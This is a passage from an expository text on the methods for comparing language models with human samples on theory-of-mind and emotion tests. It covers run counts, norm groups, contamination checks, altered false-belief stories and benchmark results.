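N is the total number of runs and k is the number of runs per model. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation that comes from differences between models rather than between runs of the same model. The averages and standard deviations that Schlegel and colleagues published for the STEU imply a ρ of about 0.7, so the 60 runs are worth about eight independent observations. The true number may be even lower, since the six models mostly got the same items right and wrong.

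Repeated runs are still worth doing because they show how precisely the researcher knows a model's average score. Lin compares them to repeated trials in an experiment and suggests 5 to 100, depending on how much the answers vary. A researcher can also decide in advance to continue until the 95% confidence interval around the average is narrow enough. Lin's options for analysing the results include averaging the runs, so that each model contributes one score, and fitting a multilevel statistical model, which separates variation between runs from variation between language models.

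Averaging a model's score over ten runs mostly cancels out good and bad luck, which still affects a person's single score. Readers therefore also need the spread of the runs to see how the model might do in a single attempt.

### Which people?

The human average in Schlegel and colleagues' comparison comes mostly from young people at universities. The STEU sample consisted of Australian undergraduates with an average age of 21, 68% of them women, and the STEM sample was a subset of it. The two GECo tests used students and university staff with an average age of 22. Only the GEMOK-Blends sample was older, with an average age of 36, and it consisted of workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

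When 97 British and American adults took the GECo management test online, they averaged 54%, nine points more than the university sample. Compared with this online group, the models' lead shrinks from 30 points to 21, and their average falls from the 95th percentile to about the 92nd. The models still do well, but a good part of their original lead depended on which people they were compared with.

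Norms can become outdated. The Italian cut-offs date from 2003, and ideas about what is embarrassing or strange may have changed since then, along with the words people use for feelings. Newer norms exist for other tests, such as the Brief Examination of Social Abilities, a 15-minute battery of seven tasks that Franca et al. (2026) gave to 466 healthy Italian adults.

Old norms have the advantage that nobody in the sample could have asked ChatGPT for the answers, as online participants now can. Strachan and colleagues excluded people who seemed to have used a language model, but a careful user is hard to spot. Schlegel and colleagues excluded online participants who finished in under 15 minutes, scored at least three standard deviations below the average on any test, or failed two very easy vocabulary questions. Someone who pasted every question into a chatbot could pass all three checks.

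Such participants make models look more ordinary. Suppose that 92% of people score below a certain model, but 10% of a new sample secretly get their answers from that model. If half of the copied answer sheets score below the model's average, the percentile becomes:

0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 50 ≈ 88

The sample's average would also rise. In L'Aquila, the researchers tested people individually with paper and pencil, which makes this kind of cheating much harder. For an online study, a researcher could test some participants under supervision and check whether they score lower.

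### Corrections for age, schooling and sex

Clinicians correct many test scores for age and schooling because they want to know whether a patient has lost an ability. An 80-year-old woman who left school at ten may score low on a reasoning test without having declined, so the correction adds points to her score. A language model has no earlier level of ability that illness could have reduced, and no row of the correction table applies to it.

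Loconte and colleagues always chose the harshest correction. On the verbal reasoning test, they treated GPT-3.5 as a person aged 31 to 45 with more than 15 years of schooling. On an estimation test, with questions such as how tall a traffic light is, they applied the correction for men.

At least one model's result depended on the age and education of the comparison group. GPT-3.5 scored 6 out of 14 for spotting absurd sentences, which is below the 5th percentile for educated people aged 31 to 45. For people aged 61 to 75 with three to seven years of schooling, the same score is between the 11th and 27th percentiles and counts as normal.

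The researchers used the harshest correction "to achieve safe conclusions". This is cautious when concluding that a model performs normally, because a score that passes the strictest standard would also pass the others. But a conclusion that a model is impaired is safest under the most lenient correction. GPT-3.5's score of 6 out of 14 fails the strict standard and passes a lenient one, so calling it impaired depends on using educated adults in mid-life as the standard.

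A better approach is to leave the model's score uncorrected and compare it with several groups of people. *Implicit Extraversion Face–Trait Judgements in Developmental Prosopagnosia* does this for people with a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces, comparing each person with younger controls, older controls and both groups together. The classification was the same every time. If a model's result is equally stable, it doesn't matter which row of the table the tester uses. Otherwise, the tester can report the range of percentiles and name the comparison group for each.

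### Reporting the comparison

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know which model was tested, how many times, and which people it was compared with. For ChatGPT-3.5's emotion score, a sound report would give the version (22 January 2024), the raw score (31 out of 58) and the number of runs (one). It would describe the human sample as 54 healthy Italians with an average age of about 21, whose answers the same team marked using the same list of words. It would also give the sample's average score and standard deviation, the model's percentile (about the 12th) and the plausible range for that percentile (roughly the 6th to the 20th), and note that the score is not corrected for age or schooling.

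A report of the model's percentile would also mention that ChatGPT was asked to be more precise after every first answer, while the paper describes no such request to the human participants. A percentile can't correct for this difference in procedure.

The number of runs matters because ChatGPT-3.5's score of 31 isn't far above the bottom 5% of human scores. If each answer were an independent draw with a 53% chance of being right, the standard deviation between runs would be about 3.8 points, so a second run could easily have scored 27, just below the 5th percentile. The score of 31 is within the normal human range, but one run isn't enough to tell whether the model would usually score in that range.

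## Checking whether the model has seen the test

A percentile compares a model with people who were mostly seeing the test for the first time. The model's training data may have contained the same stories many times, along with the right answers. This is called contamination, and it can make the score overstate the model's ability.

Published psychological tests are especially at risk of appearing in a model's training data. The best-known false belief story, in which Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out, has appeared in papers and textbooks since 1985, usually with the right answer, that Sally will look in the basket, and an explanation. Less famous tests are online too, such as the 13 Italian theory of mind stories that the L'Aquila group put in an appendix. Scoring guides often contain sample answers.

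Companies rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it for a test. In one known case, OpenAI acknowledged that it had trained GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) mention this in a footnote in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*. One of the six social reasoning tests in their study comes from BIG-bench.

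### What a right answer may reflect

Suppose Nadia leaves her bicycle in the shed, someone moves it to the garage while she is away, and a model answers that she will look in the shed. The model may have memorised this exact story and its answer from its training data. It may instead have memorised the pattern, in which someone puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the answer is the first place. It would then also give the right answer to a similar story about a violin in a wardrobe. Or it may have inferred the answer from what Nadia knows, in which case its answer should change to "the garage" if the story adds that her brother phoned to tell her about the move.

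Researchers have several ways to separate these possibilities. The table shows what each check should find.

| Check | Memorised item | Memorised pattern | Inference about what the character knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published item | Right | Right | Right |
| New item with the same logic | Wrong, or a guess | Right | Right |
| Matched control story | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| Altered item | Wrong | Wrong | Right, if the change requires no other knowledge |
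| Continuing the published text | Recites it | Doesn't recite it | Doesn't recite it |

New items with the same logic have different characters, objects and places. They can rule out a memorised item but not a memorised pattern. They may also happen to be easier or harder than the published ones, so people have to take both sets:

familiarity effect = (model's published score − model's new score) − (people's published score − people's new score)

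If a model drops from 90% to 80% on the new items and people drop from 85% to 75%, the effect of having seen the test is zero, and the model's score fell only because the new items are harder.

A matched control story removes the reason for the false belief and changes as little else as possible. It catches a model that always answers as if the character is wrong. Swapping the two places or objects also helps. In an example from *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could answer "the kitchen" just because forks are usually kept there.

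Altered items depart further from the familiar test, for instance by making a container transparent. A right answer is good evidence that the model isn't repeating a memorised pattern, unless the alteration itself has become well known. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the altered item may require knowledge that has little to do with other minds.

To test for memorised text, a researcher can give a model the first half of a published story and see whether it continues word for word. If the model's probabilities are available, the researcher can also compare the published wording with paraphrases. For example, if the average log probability per token is −1.2 for the original and between −2.6 and −3.1 for 20 paraphrases of similar length and style, the model has probably seen the original. But this doesn't show that it relied on memory when it answered the question. A negative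 result is even weaker evidence, because a model may have retained the gist and the answer without the exact words, and companies train some chatbots not to recite published text.

### Forty tasks with matched controls

The debate began in February 2023 with the first version of *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023). Kosinski wanted to avoid stories the models had already seen, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new ones in August 2021. According to Kosinski, the models' training data came from before September 2021. After criticism from reviewers, he revised the stories and added controls. The scores below come from this later version.

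Half of the 40 tasks are about moved objects, like Nadia's story, and half are about containers with misleading labels. In one of these, Sam finds a bag that is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". She reads the label and doesn't look inside. The model completes two sentences, one about what is in the bag and the other about what Sam tells a friend she has found.

In the first of three control stories, Sam opens the bag and looks inside before reading the label. In the second, the label is correct. In the third, a cousin tells Sam by phone that the bag contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, and Sam believes the cousin. The research team then swapped popcorn and chocolate in all four stories, which makes eight stories and 16 prompts per task.

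A model solves a task only if it gets all 16 prompts right. A simple average would be misleading, because a program that ignores beliefs and always names the real contents would still get 14 of the 16 prompts right. It would fail only when Sam's belief is false.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-3-davinci-002 (January 2022) | 5% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 20% |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo (March 2023) | 20% |
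| ChatGPT-4 (June 2023) | 75% |

Smaller and older models solved none of the tasks. The strict scoring, which counts a task as solved only if the model gets all 16 prompts right, also exaggerates the differences between models. A model with a 90% chance of getting each prompt right, independently of the others, would solve about 19% of the tasks (0.9¹⁶). With a 98% chance, it would solve about 72%.

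Kosinski reports that ChatGPT-4 matched six-year-old children, while the models that solved 20% of the tasks did worse than three-year-olds. The children's figures come from a review of 178 studies, which typically used less strict scoring, so the comparison probably understates how well the models do on ordinary false belief stories.

GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the original tasks, 60% after Kosinski revised the stories, and 20% after he added the controls, so much of its early success probably came from the story pattern. ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 75%. It must have used the details of the stories, since no single fixed answer passes both the false belief stories and the controls.

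### Eight small changes

*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) replied to the first version of Kosinski's paper, which had no control stories. Ullman altered two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each and tested the model that Kosinski calls GPT-3-davinci-003. One story is about the popcorn bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer when the model completed a sentence about what the character believes.

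| Story | Alteration | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Popcorn | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Popcorn | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Popcorn | A trusted friend has told Sam what is in the bag | 97% |
| Popcorn | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
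| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

The model was confident as well as wrong, but its answers also depended on the question. Ullman gave it a second sentence to complete about the transparent bag, in which Sam is delighted to have found the bag and loves eating "___". The more likely completion was "popcorn" (58%), which is correct. He had reported "chocolate" in an earlier draft, and he traced the discrepancy to an accidental double space in his prompt. With the extra space, "chocolate" was again more likely (53%).

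Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. If a machine gets a hundred simple products like 3 × 7 right but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the simple products rather than learned 99% of multiplication.

In the revised paper, Kosinski objects that Ullman chose only two of the 40 tasks, and that a few failures can't show how often a model fails. He adds that a model might fail the stories with transparent containers because it doesn't understand transparency. He compares this to an intelligence test item that poor children failed because they didn't know the word "regatta".

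Both are partly right. The multiplication argument is convincing if one step explains all the failures, but people who can multiply also make mistakes with large numbers. Some of Ullman's cat stories are also less clear than they look. In one, Mark phones John about the move, but the story still ends with the statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. The story about Mark's own belief has a similar ending, but the right answer is hard to dispute because Mark moved the cat himself.

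### A larger set of altered stories

To address the complaint about too few examples, Shapira and colleagues applied Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's stories wherever they fitted and added stories with true beliefs, for a total of 183 examples. Their paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its owner.

GPT-4 got 97.5% of the belief questions right on the original stories about moved objects, but none right when the containers were transparent or when the object was on the containers instead of in them. An older model, GPT-3's davinci-002, did worse than GPT-4 on the original stories but scored 66.7% and 71.4% on these two alterations.

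When the question was about the person who had moved the object, davinci-002 scored 93.8% and GPT-4 scored 68.8%. These percentages match 15 and 11 right answers out of 16, so the difference could be chance. The drop to zero is less likely to be. GPT-4 did much better, at 83.3%, when someone told the character about the move.

The researchers also compared Kosinski's original stories with ToMi, a set of computer-generated stories in which some beliefs are true and some false. They rewrote the ToMi questions as sentences to complete so that both sets had the same format. GPT-4 scored 87% on Kosinski's stories and 52% on ToMi, even when they left out questions about what one character thinks another believes. The GPT-3 model davinci-003 scored 87% and 21%.

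One explanation is that models had learned the pattern of the standard story. Shapira and colleagues offer two others. People seldom write stories in which someone sees popcorn and believes it is popcorn, so a model trained on human writing may tend to predict a mistaken belief. And a model trained to be helpful may treat every detail in the prompt as relevant, including a label that the character can't read.

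The data can't show which explanation is right. Models also did best on the oldest tests, which fits contamination, but researchers may have made newer tests harder because models were improving.

### New stories, and people who fail the altered ones

The five-test study by Strachan and colleagues included new items for every published test, and people took both versions. On false belief, people and models were nearly perfect on the new stories too. On the strange stories, neither people nor any model scored significantly differently on the new items than on the published ones. People and Llama 2 scored higher on the new hints than on the published ones, whereas familiarity with the published hints would have raised scores on those instead.

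The exception was GPT-3.5 on the faux pas stories, where it did worse on the new stories than on the published ones, although people did slightly better. Strachan and colleagues point out that familiarity is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-3.5 failed nearly all the published stories too. The only one it did well on may have been the story about a school competition, for which the researchers accepted two different answers.

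These results make it unlikely that the high scores came from memorised items, but the scores could still have come from memorised patterns. A referee made this objection in the reviews that Nature Human Behaviour published. The new false belief stories still had one person leaving and another moving something, so a model could pass by recognising the plot.

In the referee's own example, Anna puts concert tickets in the side pocket of her purse and leaves the purse with Beth. While Anna is away, Beth only thinks about taking them out. After Anna returns, Beth moves them to the front pocket. GPT-4 answered that Anna would check the side pocket. The referee suspected that developmental psychologists who skimmed the story might make the same mistake.

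In response, the researchers gave altered stories to people, which neither Ullman nor Shapira and colleagues had done. They wrote a standard version and four altered versions of each of three stories about moved objects. Each of 757 people read one version of one story, and each model answered each version 15 times.

In one story, Lucy puts orange juice in a cupboard and goes to school, and Mia moves it to the fridge. Strachan and colleagues report in their supplement how people answered altered versions of this story. People mostly gave the expected answer when Mia had told Lucy about the move, and when the question was about Mia. But when the containers were transparent, or the juice stood on them in plain view, people tended to say that Lucy would look where she had left it, so they failed half of the alterations that were supposed to be trivial.

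These people were not obviously wrong. In the two versions they failed, Lucy can only learn where the juice is after she comes back, whereas in the two they passed, the character already knows before returning. They may have taken "where will she look?" to mean where she would expect the juice to be as she walked in.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed both versions that people failed, and they also failed when Mia had told Lucy about the move. This last failure is the most informative, because people's answers show that the story is clear enough. However, the result also depends on wording. ChatGPT-4 was right every time on Kosinski's version of the cat story, in which Mark phones John after the move and tells him where the cat is now. In the juice story, Mia only says beforehand that she is going to move the juice.

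### From the label to the contents

The transparent container has become the standard example of an altered item. In one version, a transparent container in the freezer is full of ice cream but labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen it before, reads the label and is delighted to have found it. The test-taker must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

To answer "ice cream", a test-taker has to make several inferences:

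1. People can see what is inside a transparent container.
2. Anna looks at the container when she reads its label.
3. She recognises the ice cream.
4. She believes her eyes and not the label.
5. She is delighted because she loves what she believes is inside.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) wrote some of these inferences into the text, one at a time, to see which ones the models were missing. They used 14 stories and collected 20 answers to each version from each model. The table shows the percentage of right answers, where guessing between the two options would give 50%.

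| Change to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None (transparent container) | 22 | 20 |
| "See-through" instead of "transparent" | 19 | 20 |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19 | 20 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37 | 40 |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33 | 36 |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54 | 90 |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27 |
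| She looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56 |

GPT-4 initially scored well below chance, so it was regularly choosing the answer on the label. Explaining transparency made no difference. Adding that the character looks at the container doubled its score, and adding that she recognises the contents raised it to 90%.

The researchers added the last two rows later as controls, to check whether the extra sentence helped only because it put more words between the label and the question, or only because it mentioned something in the character's mind. Both probably helped a little, but neither accounts for the rise to 90%. The second control is imperfect because it is unclear what it means to "visualise" the contents of a container you can see into.

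Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, lean towards explaining this as a failure of physical common sense rather than theory of mind. They argue that models learn about the world only through language and have never seen a transparent bag, which makes it harder for them to infer that someone can see what is in it. Kosinski's comparison with the regatta also suggests this explanation. But telling GPT-4 that anyone could see inside didn't help, as it should have if the problem were transparency.

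GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who reads a label also sees the container, and that a person who sees ice cream knows it is ice cream. The step from seeing to knowing is an inference about minds, which Pi and colleagues call arguably a crucial part of theory of mind. When the text supplied that step, GPT-4 usually inferred the rest, including what Anna believed and why she was pleased. The failure therefore looks like a gap in theory of mind, though a narrower one than Ullman suggested. GPT-3.5 must have lacked something else, because it scored barely above chance even with the most helpful wording.

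None of these studies tested people on the container stories. Strachan and colleagues' altered stories were all about moved objects, so we don't know how many people would also choose the jam.

### What would settle the question

The journal PNAS published Kosinski's study as *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), with the same main scores. In July 2025 it published a letter in response, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* by Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025). They suspect that companies had trained newer models specifically on theory of mind tasks, because performance had risen so suddenly. Such training should make a model attribute false beliefs to people who don't hold them, so they propose the transparent container task as a check.

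GPT-4 had already failed that check in 2023, but the result doesn't show deliberate training. A model that picked up the pattern from ordinary web pages would make the same mistake. People also make it on some stories, presumably without such training.

A better suggestion in the letter is to write tasks with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects. Pang and colleagues also propose training an older model further, without otherwise tuning it. If its scores rose sharply, patterns in the training data could explain the newer models' success.

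Kosinski's paper partly answers the concern that models have seen similar tests. He accepts that models have read many stories about people with mistaken beliefs, and thinks this is how they might acquire something like theory of mind. Children also seem to learn it partly from stories and conversation. On this view, exposure to similar stories is a problem only if the model can't apply what it learned to different ones.

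In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman argue that the two sides have been testing different things. Most positive results show that a model gives the same answers as people, while most negative results come from attempts to show that it reaches its answers differently. Both can be true, just as a lookup table can give the right product without multiplying.

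The paper is also more cautious about altered items than Ullman was two years earlier. It cites Strachan and colleagues' finding that people do worse on them too, but adds that models did even worse. More elaborate alterations add demands, such as tracking more characters or reasoning about materials, and can mislead an attentive reader. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, the reader may wonder why the story includes this detail and conclude that she can rely only on the label.

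Hu and colleagues therefore recommend that testers list these extra demands, add controls for them and measure how people perform. They also recommend using models with open weights, because a company can't quietly update a copy that researchers have already downloaded.

### Reasoning models and published alterations

The failures described so far were in models from 2022 and 2023. Keller and Eisenmann's July 2026 overview still relies on studies of GPT-4 and older models when it discusses altered false belief stories. De Haan and colleagues found that newer reasoning models such as GPT-5 coped with altered stories better than earlier models had.

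One story shows how similar the newer tests are to the old ones. In it, Jake labels a shoe box himself, and Claude made the same mistake about the box that GPT-3 had made about Sam's homemade label.

Ullman predicted that success on his alterations would soon be hard to interpret. In 2023 he declined to publish a systematic method for generating them, because companies could train on the results, and he apologised in a footnote for the examples he had already disclosed. By 2025 those examples, including the transparent bag, had been online for two years with explanations of the right answers, so models from 2025 or 2026 may have seen them in training.

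Claude did better on the altered stories with its reasoning turned on. This is some evidence against simple recall, because Claude should have been able to give memorised answers in either mode. But writing out its reasoning could also help a model recognise a trick it has seen before, so the comparison doesn't rule out a memorised pattern.

A stricter test would include stories in which a familiar alteration doesn't have its usual effect. Suppose Nadia's brother moves her bicycle from the shed to a garage with a glass door. If she walks past the garage on her way in, she will probably see the bicycle and go there to get it. If frost covers the glass, or she comes in from the other side of the house, she will still look in the shed. A model that has learned to treat glass as a sign of a true belief would get the last two versions wrong. People would need to take all three versions too, since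 some of them might also miss the frost.

Other researchers have rewritten standard tests to varying degrees and given them to both children and models, as in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*. A tester can then see whether a model's score falls gradually as the stories change more, or drops sharply as soon as they look unfamiliar. The new stories have to stay private until testing ends. Sending them to a company's chatbot may expose them, but running a downloaded model on the tester's own computer avoids that risk.

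## Comparing models and subtests

Models rarely do equally well on every part of a battery. On the Italian battery, GPT-3.5 got full marks for anger but failed theory of mind, while Claude 2 passed theory of mind but was impaired on anger. A test-taker's set of subtest scores is called a profile. Clinicians use profiles to work out which ability an illness has damaged, and researchers would like to use them to find out what a model can and can't do. But subtests differ in length and difficulty, and either difference can produce a pattern that has little to do with the test-taker's abilities.

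### When a difference is real

Suppose a model gets one of three envy stories right (33%) and eight of ten anger stories (80%). This 47-point gap could easily be chance because the subtests have so few stories. A model with an 80% chance of getting any story right will get at most one of three right about 10% of the time, but at most three of ten less than 0.1% of the time. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the model is equally good at both subtests, which here is 0.20. If each subtest had 30 stories, the same percentages would give p < 0.001.

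Running the same three stories ten times shows more precisely how the model does on those three, but it is not the same as testing it on 30 different stories, because one of the three may have odd wording or a doubtful answer key.

The more comparisons a researcher makes, the more differences will appear by chance. Seven emotions make 21 pairs, so at the usual 5% level about one pair will look different even if the model is equally good at all seven. With 22 models and 46 tasks, comparing every pair of models on every task takes 10,626 tests, and about 530 would be significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 21 pairs, a difference would count as significant only if p were below 0.0024.

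When two models answer the same questions, only the questions on which they differ help to separate them. Gong and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B with its reasoning on and off, and on questions about four nested beliefs it got 107 right with reasoning and 97 without. Fifty-eight questions were right both times, 49 only with reasoning and 39 only without. McNemar's test uses the last two numbers:

χ² = (49 − 39)² / (49 + 39) ≈ 1.1

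This corresponds to p ≈ 0.29, so the totals don't show that reasoning helped, even though the two settings succeeded on quite different questions.

Subtests differ in difficulty, and some have ceiling effects, so each needs its own human scores from the same items. A model that scores 95% on one subtest and 70% on another has no special weakness on the second if people's scores drop just as much.

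### Six tasks, each with human scores

Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, collected such scores for the EPITOME battery. Their main model was GPT-3 (text-davinci-002). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | People | GPT-3 | GPT-3's percentile | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 83 | 74 | – | 0.008 |
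| Nested beliefs | 84 | 73 | 16th | 0.003 |
| Short story | 46 | 62 | 73rd | 0.32 |
| Strange stories | 86 | 83 | 36th | 0.73 |
| Indirect requests | 63 | 50 | 11th | 0.41 |
| "Some" and "all", experiment 1 | 59 | 25 | 19th | < 0.001 |
| "Some" and "all", experiment 2 | 73 | 45 | 12th | < 0.001 |

The false belief task has no percentile because each person answered only one question.

Jones and colleagues count three tasks on which GPT-3 did not differ significantly from people, but only the strange stories are a convincing match. In the indirect request task, a remark may or may not be a request. If a passenger says the car is stuffy, she probably wants the driver to open a window, unless she knows that the windows are jammed. GPT-3 treated every remark as a request, whatever the speaker knew, and so scored 50%. People were significantly less likely to interpret a remark as a request when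 the speaker knew about the obstacle. The difference in accuracy was not significant, but the test had only 16 pairs of passages, and GPT-3 was at the 11th percentile.

The short story is Ernest Hemingway's *The End of Something*, about a couple breaking up. GPT-3 did better than 73% of people on questions about the characters' thoughts and feelings. It also got every reading comprehension question right, as did 55 of the people. Those 55 averaged 57% on the questions about thoughts and feelings, and GPT-3 scored exactly in the middle of that group. Its advantage over the whole sample therefore seems to come from better reading comprehension.

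GPT-3 did worst on the task that tests what a speaker implies by "some". If a vet has examined all three kittens and says that some are deaf, she implies that not all of them are, but if she has examined only two, she implies nothing about the third. The test-taker has to combine what the speaker says with what the speaker knows. People also did poorly on the first of the task's two experiments, and Jones and colleagues suspect that its wording was ambiguous, so the second is better evidence that GPT-3 is weak at this task.

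Even these human scores depend on which participants are counted. In the false belief study, the researchers excluded 513 of 1,156 people for failing a question that checked whether they had followed the story, so the 83% covers only people who passed.

### Eleven models and 73 schoolchildren

In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2023), van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues compared 11 models with children. Van Dijk reprints the paper as a thesis chapter in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines* (2025). Thirty-seven children aged 7 and 8 took false belief tests and a test with seven strange stories, and 36 aged 9 and 10 took a test of nested mental states. Four of the models were base models, trained only to continue text, and the other seven had been trained to follow instructions.

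The false belief and strange stories came in three versions: the original, one with new names and objects, and a completely new story. Most of the larger models scored above the children on first-order false beliefs. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so on second-order beliefs, and both scored well below the children on the completely new second-order story. That last result apparently comes from a single story, so it is weak evidence about second-order beliefs in general.

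Rewriting the strange stories hardly affected the scores of the larger instruction-trained models, and GPT-4's score was nearly perfect. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that books and web forums are full of jokes, lies and sarcasm but provide less training in working out who saw what. On a previously unpublished version of the nested mental states test, GPT-4 was the only model that consistently outscored the children.

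The children's scores are a low baseline. They averaged only 45% on first-order beliefs and 23% on second-order ones, although most children their age pass the first-order test. They had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them, and the explanation was worth two of the three points. A model that scores "above child level" has therefore outscored seven-year-olds on a task that also tests reading and typing.

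### Beliefs up to the sixth order

Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison with adults in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories with 20 true-or-false statements each, half about facts and half about characters' mental states. They count the reader's own belief as the first order, so a second-order statement is about one character's belief. They collected one answer from each of 29,259 people in Britain and tested five models from Google and OpenAI.

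Across all the mental-state statements, people scored 90%, GPT-4 89%, Flan-PaLM 84%, PaLM 59%, GPT-3.5 53% and LaMDA 50%. LaMDA answered "true" every time. The table gives scores by order for people and the two best models.

| | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93 | 82 | 98 | 82 |
| GPT-4 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 93 |
| Flan-PaLM | 95 | 79 | 77 | 71 |

Street and colleagues say that GPT-4 exceeded adults at the sixth order, but their test found no significant difference there. Each order has only 14 statements, which they presented in four ways, making 56 answers. GPT-4's lead at the sixth order comes to six answers. The only significant difference between GPT-4 and people was at the fifth order, where people did better.

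They also suggest that people may switch to a new way of thinking at the fifth order, because people did better there than at the fourth. A simpler explanation would be that a few of the fourth-order statements were hard, since both models' scores also dipped at the fourth order. The researchers looked for something unusual in those statements and found nothing.

The human scores are based on the majority's answer to each statement, not on an average person's answers. If each person had a 70% chance of being right about a statement, the majority of a group of 50 would almost always be right. GPT-4 matched the majority's score, so it probably did better than a typical participant.

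A high order doesn't guarantee a hard question either. If Nadia, her brother and a neighbour all watch the bicycle go into the garage and see each other watching, that one event is enough for a reader to work out where Nadia thinks her brother thinks the neighbour thinks the bicycle is. You and colleagues therefore count how many different events a reader needs to work through the layers of a question. They had a language model do the counting for Street and colleagues' test. The sixth-order statements needed 2 events on average, and no statement needed more than 3. Sometimes the story states directly what one character thinks another believes.

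You and colleagues then wrote questions in which every layer depends on a different event. Their October 2026 study is the newest published comparison of models on theory of mind that includes people. It covers four large models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and two smaller ones (Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B). The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the four large models answered without reasoning first. In the table, "first-order" means one character's belief.

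| Model | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

The people in the study, who couldn't reread the stories, did no better. They got 7% right at the fourth order, compared with 42% on similar questions that allowed a shortcut. GPT-6 Sol's lead at the fourth order is larger than chance would explain with 200 questions, although all the questions come from variations on ten plots.

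### Which tasks still separate models

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5.1, on 46 tasks. The test has 8,513 entries in Chinese and English, and every question has four options. The Llama 2 models averaged 45% to 55%, while the best models of late 2025 scored above 80%.

Current models score similarly on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language, mostly between 80% and 95%. Their scores on beliefs and knowledge vary widely. For tasks that earlier language model tests included, the share of correct answers per question clusters between 90% and 100%. For the researchers' new tasks, it is below 60% on many questions.

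The averages also hide large differences between similar tasks. The models averaged about 95% on a task about desires in which a character wants several things at once. They averaged about 60% on another, in which they had to recognise that somebody else may like a food they wouldn't choose themselves. Mixtral-8x7B scored nearly 100% on the first and 65% on the second.

The models scored lowest on working out what another person perceives. Their median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have been making systematic mistakes. The human annotators agreed on every answer. But the researchers made one of these tasks, about how a scene looks from someone else's position, by swapping the names of objects in five examples. A model that misreads one example will get a whole series of questions wrong, so the task is much less informative than its length suggests.

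Tong and colleagues also arranged six of the tasks in the order in which children acquire the abilities. Children first learn that people like different things, then that what people know depends on what they have perceived, and later understand false beliefs and hidden emotions. Many models showed nearly the reverse pattern, scoring higher on the abilities children acquire later. Qwen-7B-Chat scored 5%, 28%, 52%, 40%, 68% and 71% on the six tasks, from earliest to latest. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on the See-Know Task, which requires judging whether a character has perceived enough to know something.

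The researchers conclude that models imitate theory of mind by matching patterns in language, without the grounding in perception that children have. But the comparison with children is loose, because no children answered these questions. Toddlers show that they understand other people's tastes by handing over the food they like, whereas the models chose among four written answers. Children might also find a written question about seeing and knowing harder than one about feelings.

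The weakness is more believable because it has appeared in other studies. When Pi and colleagues studied the transparent container stories, GPT-4 failed to infer that a person who sees ice cream knows it is there. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) had models label the beliefs in 895 stories, and one of the hardest parts was deciding which characters had access to which information. GPT-5.1's 62% is also surprising because the model wrote most of the questions in *CogToM*, and the researchers revised or dropped those where its answer differed from the annotators', which should have raised its score.

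### Size, training and reasoning effort

Larger models usually do better, but not on every task. Jones and colleagues tested four sizes of the base GPT-3 model. From the smallest to the largest, scores rose from 51% to 61% on false beliefs and from 19% to 75% on strange stories, but stayed near 50% on indirect requests. Size is a fair guide only among models of the same family and date. In Tong and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-7B beat the older Llama-2-13B, which has nearly twice as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

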